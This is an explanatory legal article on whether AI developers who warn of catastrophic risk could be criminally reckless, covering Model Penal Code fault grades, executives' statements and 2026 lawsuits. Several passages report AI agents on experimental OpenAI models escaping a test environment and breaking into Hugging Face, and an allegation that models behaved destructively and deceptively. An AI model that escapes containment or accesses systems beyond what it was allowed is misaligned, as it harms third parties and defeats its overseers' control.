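# Criminal Recklessness and AI Developers Who Publicly Acknowledge Catastrophic Risk

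## Recklessness and the other grades of criminal fault

Criminal recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk of harm without a good enough reason. It comes up most often in cases about driving or firearms. The leaders of several AI companies have said in public that the technology they are building could kill very large numbers of people. This raises the question of whether it is a crime for a company to carry on with work that its chief executive says has a real chance of ending in mass death.

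The answer depends on what a prosecutor has to prove and on what "reckless" means in a criminal statute, which is much narrower than its everyday meaning. Both are matters of general criminal law, and they are easier to explain with the example of a van with bad brakes than with an AI system.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

A conviction generally requires a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*). An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, links the mental element to the severity of punishment. A convicted person can lose their liberty and in rare cases their life, so society mostly reserves punishment for people who deliberately did something prohibited and, with some exceptions, spares those who caused harm by accident.

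American lawyers usually take the details from the *Model Penal Code* (1962) of the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and legal scholars. The code is a template with no legal force until a legislature adopts some of it. A large majority of states changed their laws under its influence, according to Lehman and Phelps's legal encyclopaedia entry *Model Penal Code*, although some of its provisions now look outdated. Section 2.01 requires a voluntary act, which rules out reflexes and movements during sleep. A failure to act counts only if the offence expressly covers it or another law imposes a duty to act. A bystander who watches a danger grow therefore commits no crime by doing nothing, unless the law already required them to step in.

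Some offences also require a result. Manslaughter requires a death, whereas an endangerment offence may require only danger. If the offence requires a result, the prosecutor must show that the defendant caused it. The usual starting point is the "but for" test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes this test in a comparison of civil liability across legal systems. It adds that every legal system regards the test as too broad on its own and narrows it with further judgments about how far responsibility should extend. Criminal courts approach causation in much the same way.

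The prosecution must prove all of these elements beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally decline to express this standard as a percentage, but it is far more demanding than the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claimant to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The burden occasionally shifts to the defendant. Under section 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant may plead that he reasonably relied on an official statement of the law, such as a grant of permission, that later proved to be wrong. He must prove this defence, but only to the civil standard.

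State of mind is often the hardest element of a crime to prove because nobody can observe it directly. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to go by "what he did, what he said and all the circumstances of the case". A jury can therefore weigh a defendant's own words along with the other evidence.

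### The four grades, with one driver

The *Model Penal Code* has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The examples below all involve a delivery driver at the top of a steep street, in a van with faulty brakes, with a pedestrian crossing at the bottom. In each one, the van runs through the crossing and kills someone. The examples differ only in the driver's mental state and the background facts needed to account for it.

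In the first version, the driver wants a particular man on the crossing dead and sends the van down the hill hoping the brakes fail. The driver acts with purpose because killing the man is the driver's "conscious object", even if the plan was unlikely to work. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable. If the bullet hits, the assassin still intended the death, and a different rule would let people attempt long shots with impunity.

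Now suppose that the driver wants only to wreck the van for the insurance money, but the van has no working brakes and the crossing is full of schoolchildren. She acts knowingly, because she is aware that a death is "practically certain". English lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton takes the standard example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. In it, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off.

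Recklessness requires much less certainty. A mechanic told the driver that morning that the brakes were badly worn and could fail on a steep hill, and she understood him. She thinks the brakes will probably hold, and she takes the hill anyway because the other route is ten minutes longer.

In the last version, no mechanic has warned the driver. The brake pedal has been soft for weeks and a warning light is on, but she has never thought about it. She is negligent if she should have been aware of the risk and her failure to notice it was serious enough. The reckless driver and the negligent driver may create the same danger to the same people, but only the reckless driver knew about it.

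If a statute defines an offence without naming a mental element, section 2.02(3) of the *Model Penal Code* requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Recklessness is therefore the ordinary minimum for a crime, and a legislature that wants to punish anything less must say so in the statute. Proof of a higher grade of fault also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a driver on trial for recklessness cannot defend herself by showing that she was certain someone would die. The grade of fault can also determine the grade of the offence, so one death may support a charge of murder or of something much less serious.

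A mistake matters if it removes the required state of mind. A driver who honestly believes that the garage replaced her brakes last week is not consciously disregarding the risk that they will fail, though she may still be negligent if her belief was careless. A mistake about the criminal law itself is usually no defence, because under section 2.02(9) the prosecution need not show that the defendant knew or suspected that the conduct was an offence.

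### The wording of section 2.02(2)(c)

Under the definition, a person acts recklessly with respect to an element of an offence when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will result from his conduct. The disregard must also amount to "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" expected of a law-abiding person in the same situation, given the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct and the circumstances known to the actor.

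Under that wording, a prosecutor must prove that the risk was both substantial and unjustifiable, that the defendant consciously disregarded it, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

The text sets no numerical threshold for a *substantial risk*, but it contains two limits that are easy to miss. The risk must be of the harm named in the offence. On a manslaughter charge, that means the risk of killing someone, so a driver's awareness that his van might lose a wing mirror is irrelevant. The risk must also be that the defendant's own conduct will cause the harm, so the general danger of roads is not enough.

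*Conscious disregard* requires that the driver actually had the risk in mind. An unopened letter from her mechanic does not show this by itself, although a jury might infer from other evidence that she knew what was in it.

*Unjustifiability.* People often take serious risks for good reasons. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the official notes to that state's version of the rule, cites an example from the reporter who drafted the original definition. A surgeon may create even a substantial risk without being reckless, because the operation serves a proper purpose. Similarly, if our driver takes the hill to get a passenger who is bleeding to death to the hospital at the bottom, the case against her is much weaker, even though the risk from her brakes is the same.

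The definition's *gross deviation* requirement leaves the jury to decide whether the conduct fell far enough below what a law-abiding person would do to deserve criminal condemnation. For example, many people put off a brake service for a month, and most would admit that they shouldn't, but hardly anyone thinks they should go to prison for it.

The resulting test combines a subjective element, the defendant's own awareness of the risk, with an objective one, gross deviation from how other people behave. The text does not settle how the parts of the test fit together, particularly whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate requirements or are weighed together, so that a small risk might be enough if the reason for running it is bad enough. The Hawaii commentary acknowledges that nobody can define precisely which risks the criminal law forbids a person to ignore.

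State versions vary slightly. Oregon's, as given in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025), explicitly requires awareness, covering a person who "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk. It also measures the deviation against a standard of care instead of the model text's standard of conduct. Either difference is unlikely to decide many cases.

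### Civil negligence, civil recklessness and plain criticism

Much of the law on dangerous products and activities is civil. A person who injures someone through ordinary carelessness has to pay compensation. Criminal negligence requires more. A teaching text on Open Casebook, a free online library of law-school casebooks, describes a "plus factor" that many jurisdictions require before carelessness becomes a crime, and uses *People v. Cabrera* (2008) to show how hard that factor is to define. In that case, New York's highest court threw out the homicide convictions of a teenage driver who had taken a bend too fast and crashed, killing three passengers. The court held that speeding alone, though careless, was not criminal negligence.

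Recklessness also has a civil meaning, which is looser than the criminal one. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a case about prisoner safety. A person can generally be reckless in civil law if the risk was so obvious that he should have known of it, but criminal law generally requires that he actually knew. A civil judgment that a company behaved recklessly would therefore not establish that anyone there had the state of mind required for criminal recklessness, and it would also rest on a lower standard of proof.

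The consequences also differ. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, an essay published by Tech Policy Press, points out that damages only move money from one party to another. A conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and can lead to orders that withdraw a product, or put a company on probation and make it run a supervised compliance programme. The essay argues for using criminal law more, but its account of what a conviction adds also explains why the threshold is high.

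"Reckless" can also be plain criticism, which doesn't require showing what anyone was aware of. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used the word in September 2026 for decisions by OpenAI's leadership. He was opening an inquiry into an incident that July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Even a formal pleading can sound more criminal than it is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the same incident in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, but it is a civil suit in which nobody faces prison.

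### England and the civil-law countries

English law now also uses a subjective test. As Ashton notes, a person can no longer be reckless by creating a danger without noticing it. The House of Lords made that change in *R v G* (2003), which asks whether the defendant was aware of a risk and whether it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. The English test does not separately require that the risk be substantial or the deviation gross, so as written, it is broader than the American one.

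Many civil-law systems, including Germany's, have no middle category that corresponds to recklessness and instead treat the conduct it would cover as either intentional or negligent. A driver who foresees that someone may die, and accepts that outcome if it comes, acts with conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), a form of intention, while one who seriously trusts that the death will not happen is guilty only of conscious negligence. Both drivers are aware of the risk, so their attitude to it determines whether the killing is treated as intentional or negligent.

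### Criminal proceedings against AI developers so far

As far as public reporting up to late November 2026 shows, no prosecutor has charged an AI developer or its executives with recklessness over catastrophic risk. The closest case is a criminal inquiry into OpenAI that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened in April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on a different legal theory, the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's management charts and its policies on users who threaten harm. The inquiry concerns a shooting that has already happened, and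 a company's general warnings about its technology would play at most a small part in it.

Uthmeier also brought a civil case on June 1, and in late September he made a further filing in it that seeks to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Earlier that month, he proposed legislation to create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal may mean he doubts that existing offences cover such conduct, though he may only want a clearer statute.

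Legal experts are cautious about the July break-in and similar incidents at other companies. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some told the Associated Press a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, because the systems acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack. The point about design is stronger against a charge that requires intent than against a charge of recklessness, where the prosecution does not have to show that anyone wanted the harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker a comparison much closer to recklessness. The owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked, he said, did not intend what the tiger does next but knew that it could happen. Nelson did not go as far as calling AI models unlocked tigers. He expected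 the argument over accountability to centre on what the companies knew while developing the models and on the guardrails they had in place.

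## What developers have said about catastrophic risk and how lawsuits use it

A lawyer who wants to show what AI developers knew can start with their leaders' public statements. These go back more than a decade and vary considerably in legal weight. Some are passing remarks about AI in general from people who did not yet run an AI company, while others appear in formal documents about a company's own products. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk from one's own conduct, so a statement's weight depends on who made it, when they made it, what event they had in mind, and whose technology they were talking about.

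Two civil complaints from 2026 quote many of the best-known statements by developers about catastrophic risk. The Florida Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The law firm Platkin LLP filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* for four nonprofit groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The main statements, from these complaints and elsewhere, appear below in date order.

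| Date | Speaker | Wording | Event described | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Unspecified | AI in general |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction | AI in general |
| June 2015 | Sam Altman | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | AI in general |
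| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 may produce "advice on committing crimes" | Help with crime | OpenAI's own product |
| April 2023 | Elon Musk | AI could cause "civilization destruction" | Collapse of civilisation | AI in general |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and many others | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Extinction | AI in general |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence could "lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" | Loss of control or extinction | A type of system OpenAI hoped to build |
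| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Severe harms include those that "permanently destroy humanity" | Extinction or similar | Human-level AI in general |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Undefined bad outcome | AI in general |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | Extinction | AI in general |
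| November 2026 | Anthropic | "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" | A disaster too large to insure | Anthropic's own business |

### Chief executives' forecasts

Altman's June 2015 remark has been quoted in several wordings. Florida's lawyers took theirs from a 6 June 2015 post by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, where it continues "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The nonprofits' lawyers relied on a 2024 Stanford article, where it ends "there will be great companies created". The meaning is the same, but a prosecutor would want a recording to establish the exact words.

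The date is a bigger problem, because OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December 2015, six months after the remark. In June, Altman was running Y Combinator, a startup investor, and was not talking about anything OpenAI had built. The remark also sounds like a joke, although Florida's lawyers insist it is "no joke".

Altman's blog post from February 2015 is more considered and describes how the harm would happen, but it also predates OpenAI. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence would not have to be evil to "kill us all", because a system that did not care about people might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. Florida's complaint dates the post to 11 February, and the nonprofits' complaint dates it to 25 February.

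Both complaints also draw on a 2016 *New Yorker* profile in which Altman said he kept guns, gold and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. Florida's lawyers present these as preparations for an attack by AI. In the profile, Altman also mentioned a lethal synthetic virus and nuclear war over scarce resources, so the stockpile is poor evidence of how likely he thought an AI attack was.

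An answer Altman gave Fox News in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, is probably more useful to a plaintiff. Asked why people should be nervous about AI, he described systems that could design new pathogens or hack into computers. He was still talking about what AI could become, but he was running a company that built AI, and he named specific dangers that the company could test for.

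Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the rest of the forecast, a three in four chance that AI's future goes well. "Really, really badly" could cover outcomes in which few people die, such as a permanent dictatorship, so the 25% may not be Amodei's p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In a homicide case, a prosecutor would need to know how much of the 25% involved deaths.

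The nonprofits' lawyers partly fill this gap by adding that, according to Amodei, the threat includes a large-scale biological attack. They cite a July 2023 news report on a Senate hearing, which is about two years older than the estimate. Amodei made both statements, but separately, and the combination is more specific than either one.

Musk's phrase "summoning the demon" does not describe any event that a court could assess. He was clearer in 2023, when he told Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and Axios reports that he has put the risk as high as 20%. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been more restrained. In the passage the nonprofits quote, he listed concerns about cybersecurity, biological risks and keeping human control over superintelligence, but did not estimate their probability.

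### The joint statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, along with hundreds of researchers and public figures.

Unlike Amodei's later estimate, this statement is clear about which event it means. Anyone who signed it would struggle to claim afterwards that the possibility had never occurred to them. However, it gives no probability and does not mention any company or product. The signatories also called for the risk to be reduced, which a defence lawyer would cite as a sign that they took it seriously.

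### Employees and board members

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X, accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

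A plaintiff would probably find the comment about the missing plan more useful than the percentage, because it concerns a precaution that the speaker's own employer had not worked out. But an employee can be wrong about what his company has planned, and Hubinger's belief is not automatically attributable to Anthropic or its executives. It is also unclear whom he meant by "we". Axios found that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

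Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a warning around the same time, just after joining the company's board and safety committee. He expects that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment (better methods of making AI act as intended), humanity will lose control permanently, and then "most people could die". Because a director helps oversee the company, OpenAI would find his warning harder to dismiss than a researcher's. But since the prediction is conditional, OpenAI could reply that it intends to solve alignment first.

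Former OpenAI staff have complained more about working practices than about extinction. Jan Leike helped lead the company's "superalignment" team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. When he left that post in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This sort of complaint could matter more to a recklessness charge than a forecast of catastrophe, because it concerns what the company did about a risk it had already acknowledged.

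### Research papers and formal disclosures

Google DeepMind's 145-page paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is mainly about preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. The nonprofits quote it secondhand, from a Fortune article. According to their complaint, the researchers thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. The phrase "permanently destroy humanity" describes one kind of severe harm without giving its probability. The company could also point to the paper as evidence of precautions.

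OpenAI warned about human extinction in its July 2023 announcement of the superalignment team. The warning is stronger evidence than anything Altman said in 2015 because it came from the company itself and concerned technology the company was trying to build. But it was about a future superintelligence, not the chatbot OpenAI was selling at the time.

Anthropic made its most formal disclosure on 10 November 2026, in the second amendment to its registration statement, or S-1, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The nonprofits' lawyers report that the amendment includes a warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the warning as a casual remark, because directors and senior officers sign a registration statement and investors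 can sue if it omits an important risk. But the lawyers who draft these documents have a strong incentive to list every risk they can think of, however unlikely, and the quoted passage concerns the size of the harm, not its likelihood.

Safety frameworks and system cards are the most specific documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its test results and known hazards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it adopted stricter safeguards, explaining that it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. That statement concerned a named product and a recognised way of killing many people, and it also explained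 the precautions Anthropic was taking.

### How plaintiffs use the statements

Developers can be sued for voicing concern about AI risk as well as for continuing development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the companies in September 2026, alleging that they illegally coordinated a slowdown in AI development and made subscriptions less valuable as a result. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

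In the safety cases, a developer's warning can help prove that a danger exists, since the developer is well placed to know, and that the developer was aware of it. Florida uses the warnings mainly to show awareness, while the nonprofits also cite them as expert evidence of the danger itself. Both cases are civil, so the burden of proof is lower than in a criminal trial.

### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

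Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, filed the civil complaint on 1 June 2026 in the state circuit court for Highlands County, separately from his criminal inquiry. The defendants are five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The rest allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

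None of these is a criminal charge, although the nuisance count cites section 823.01 of the Florida Statutes, which makes certain nuisances a misdemeanour. Uthmeier uses the count to seek money and a court order to end the alleged nuisance. The trade practices claims carry civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can be wilful even if the defendant only should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which would not be enough for criminal recklessness.

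Near the start of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life caused by his firms' conduct". A later section, headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them", opens with Altman's June 2015 remark, then cites his survival supplies and his 2023 answer about pathogens and hacking. The lawyers argue that he planned for his own safety and neglected everyone else's.

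The 2015 remark is weak evidence of what anyone knew about ChatGPT, which came out seven years later. Florida also uses the extinction warnings in its design claim, arguing that the defendants released ChatGPT despite knowing its potential to cause harm, including, "according to them", human extinction. But the warnings it quotes concern superhuman systems, and the complaint does not show that anyone at OpenAI thought the ChatGPT models on sale could end humanity.

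The allegations about particular products are stronger. Florida quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model could respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that it cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida links GPT-4o to several deaths. If the state proved all of this, it would have shown that OpenAI knew of a hazard and cut short a precaution, and that Altman himself made the decision, without relying on a forecast about superintelligence.

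The gross negligence count uses the phrase "conscious disregard", which also appears in the *Model Penal Code*, but takes it from Florida's civil law on punitive damages. That law covers conduct showing "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. Indifference can be easier to prove than awareness, and the complaint alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger. To win punitive damages, Florida would need clear and convincing evidence, an intermediate standard that is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

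Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding the dangers of ChatGPT and making no effort to tell the public about them, but it relies partly on interviews and blog posts by the chief executive, Sam Altman, to show that the company knew of them. Altman mentioned the risk of extinction to reporters, so it is hard to argue that he concealed it.

Florida's best answer is that the public warnings and the alleged concealment concern different harms. The complaint accuses OpenAI of concealing self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline among young users while advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. A parent would not have learned about those dangers from hearing Altman talk about the end of the world. This answer is slightly weaker for violence. Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest violence, but the GPT-4 report publicly acknowledged that the model could give advice on crimes.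 OpenAI can argue that it disclosed the problem, and Florida can reply that few parents read technical reports.

A criminal prosecutor would not face this difficulty, because recklessness does not require deception. If a driver tells her passengers that the brakes are bad and then drives down a steep hill anyway, her warning makes it easier to prove that she consciously disregarded the risk.

### Florida's injunction motion and the pause in training

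In September 2026, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without outside oversight. The request went further than the June complaint, which focused on ChatGPT and its marketing. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

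Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded to the filing by saying that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for the time being and would add more safeguards before starting again. He added that OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion may not have caused the pause. A Fortune headline from 26 September described OpenAI as pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment.

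Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, they want an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on those suits.

### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

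The nonprofits' suit relies most on developers' own words. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new frontier models.

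In the complaint, the lawyers treat the executives' statements partly as expert opinion. After describing the companies' predictions of disaster, they add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also allege that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of every person on Earth. The chief executives' statements in paragraphs 7 to 11 do not quite support that allegation, because the only percentage in them is Amodei's 25%, which is not an estimate of extinction.

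The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones;
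- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct creates a public nuisance. According to ABC News, they claim the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These allegations are close to California's civil definition of a nuisance.

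The Unfair Competition Law is a civil statute, but a business practice can be "unlawful" under it for violating another law, including a criminal one such as the Penal Code, even if no prosecutor has brought a charge. Public nuisance is a misdemeanour in California, as is some unauthorised access to computers. Press accounts of the nonprofits' case do not mention a criminal statute among the laws allegedly broken. If the plaintiffs did rely on one, a judge could find that the companies had violated it for the purposes of an injunction, but that finding would not be a criminal conviction.

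Families have used a similar technique in wrongful death cases. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) identifies the parents of Zane Shamblin as the first to sue OpenAI on a manslaughter theory. They are still seeking compensation, but they argue that OpenAI and Altman caused their son's death through criminal negligence, and that this breach of criminal law automatically makes both defendants negligent in civil law.

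CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating the danger "knowingly". An unfair competition claim does not generally require proof of what a business knew, but knowledge can matter more in a public nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes because they had known it was hazardous. The plaintiffs may hope to use the executives' warnings as the same kind of proof. However, the paint makers had promoted a specific product for a use that was already harming children, whereas a forecast about AGI concerns a system that its developer has yet to build.

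The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. Private plaintiffs can bring an unfair competition claim only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. They do not have to show that an AI catastrophe has injured them.

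Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant as of 13 November.

### California's case against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own case in the same court, a date confirmed by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The state's case uses the same unfair competition law and adds a public nuisance claim. While the nonprofits use the developers' warnings, California focuses on OpenAI's reassurances. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

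The California Attorney General says OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company knew these models could behave destructively and deceptively but deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments. The state calls the July break-in "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies".

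California's approach may be more useful in a future recklessness case than developers' general warnings about catastrophe, because it depends on what OpenAI knew about particular models and a particular testing environment before the harm occurred. A prosecutor would still have to prove that knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, and would need a criminal offence that fits the conduct.

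## Substantial risk: how likely and how grave

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the jury decides how likely a harm must be for its risk to be "substantial". The Code's drafters conceded in 1955 comments, reproduced by the Hawaii State Legislature, that any statement of the final test would "beg the question". A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts gives jurors factors to weigh but no percentage.

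AI developers often state the risk of catastrophe as a percentage. No statute sets a figure to compare it with, so a prosecutor would have to argue from decided cases, most of which concern a danger to one person or a few.

### The skier and the revolver

The most useful case is the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000). Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, finished work at Vail on the last day of the 1997 season and skied straight down a steep, bumpy slope. A local judge skiing there thought Hall was going about three times the judge's own speed, leaning back with his arms out for balance. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him, and could not stop before he hit and killed Allen Cobb.

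A county judge threw out the charge of reckless manslaughter. On appeal, a district judge agreed, reasoning that death had to be "at least more likely than not" for the risk to be substantial, and that skiing too fast does not usually cause death. The state's supreme court reversed, holding that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Its example was a person who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. By the same reasoning, a high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

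The court accepted that the risk of Hall killing someone was "probably slight". A detective had testified that he knew of only two other deaths in eleven years from collisions between skiers on the mountain. The court still sent Hall to trial, because Hall's skiing was exactly the kind that could cause this rare result.

That ruling came at a preliminary stage, where judges read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and ask only whether there is probable cause. The jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide instead of manslaughter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*, he received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, and had to pay Cobb's family $18,000. In Colorado, both offences require the same degree of risk, so the jury must have thought the risk was substantial, but it may have doubted that Hall was aware of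 it.

The judges also warned against describing conduct too generally. Driving a truck is not especially dangerous, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway is. Installing a heater is normally safe, but in a Connecticut case the installer had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. "Releasing an AI model" is also too general, so a prosecutor would need to identify the model, what it could do, and which safeguards it lacked.

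The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946) is at the other end of the scale. James Malone, aged 17, suggested a game of "Russian Poker" to his friend William Long, aged 13, at the lunch counter of a dairy store. He put a revolver containing one cartridge against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times, firing the fatal shot on the third pull. The court upheld a conviction for second-degree murder and a sentence of five to ten years, finding that the consequences were "at least sixty per cent certain". It did not explain the figure, but it described the game as using a five-chamber cylinder, and three chambers out of five is 60%.

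Malone's case does not set a minimum probability for recklessness. The charge was murder, which required malice, and the court did not suggest that a 40% risk would have been too low to convict him. The case is more helpful on how to calculate risk across repeated acts. One pull of the trigger carried a 20% chance of firing, and the court reached 60% by treating all three pulls as a single course of conduct.

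### Whether gravity counts towards "substantial"

Scholars disagree about whether "substantial" refers to probability alone. *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (Simons 2003) sets out two readings. Under one, a defendant would have to be aware of at least a fixed probability of the harm, for example 5%, whether the harm was a death or the sale of beer to a 17-year-old. Recklessness would then work like knowledge, whose threshold does not vary with how serious the harm is.

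On the other reading, the minimum probability varies. It might fall as the harm gets worse, so that a 1% risk of death would count as substantial but a risk of injury would have to reach 10%. It might also fall as the reason for taking the risk gets worse. Simons gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air to frighten people. The chance of killing anyone is tiny, but there is no good reason for taking it.

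The code's official commentary supports both readings. It refers to awareness of a substantial risk as a separate requirement, which suggests a fixed minimum. But in a footnote, the drafters allowed that "less substantial risks might suffice" where there was "no pretense of any justification" for running them. The footnote makes the required probability depend on justification. It does not mention gravity, and the definition's nearest reference to gravity is the phrase "nature and degree" of the risk.

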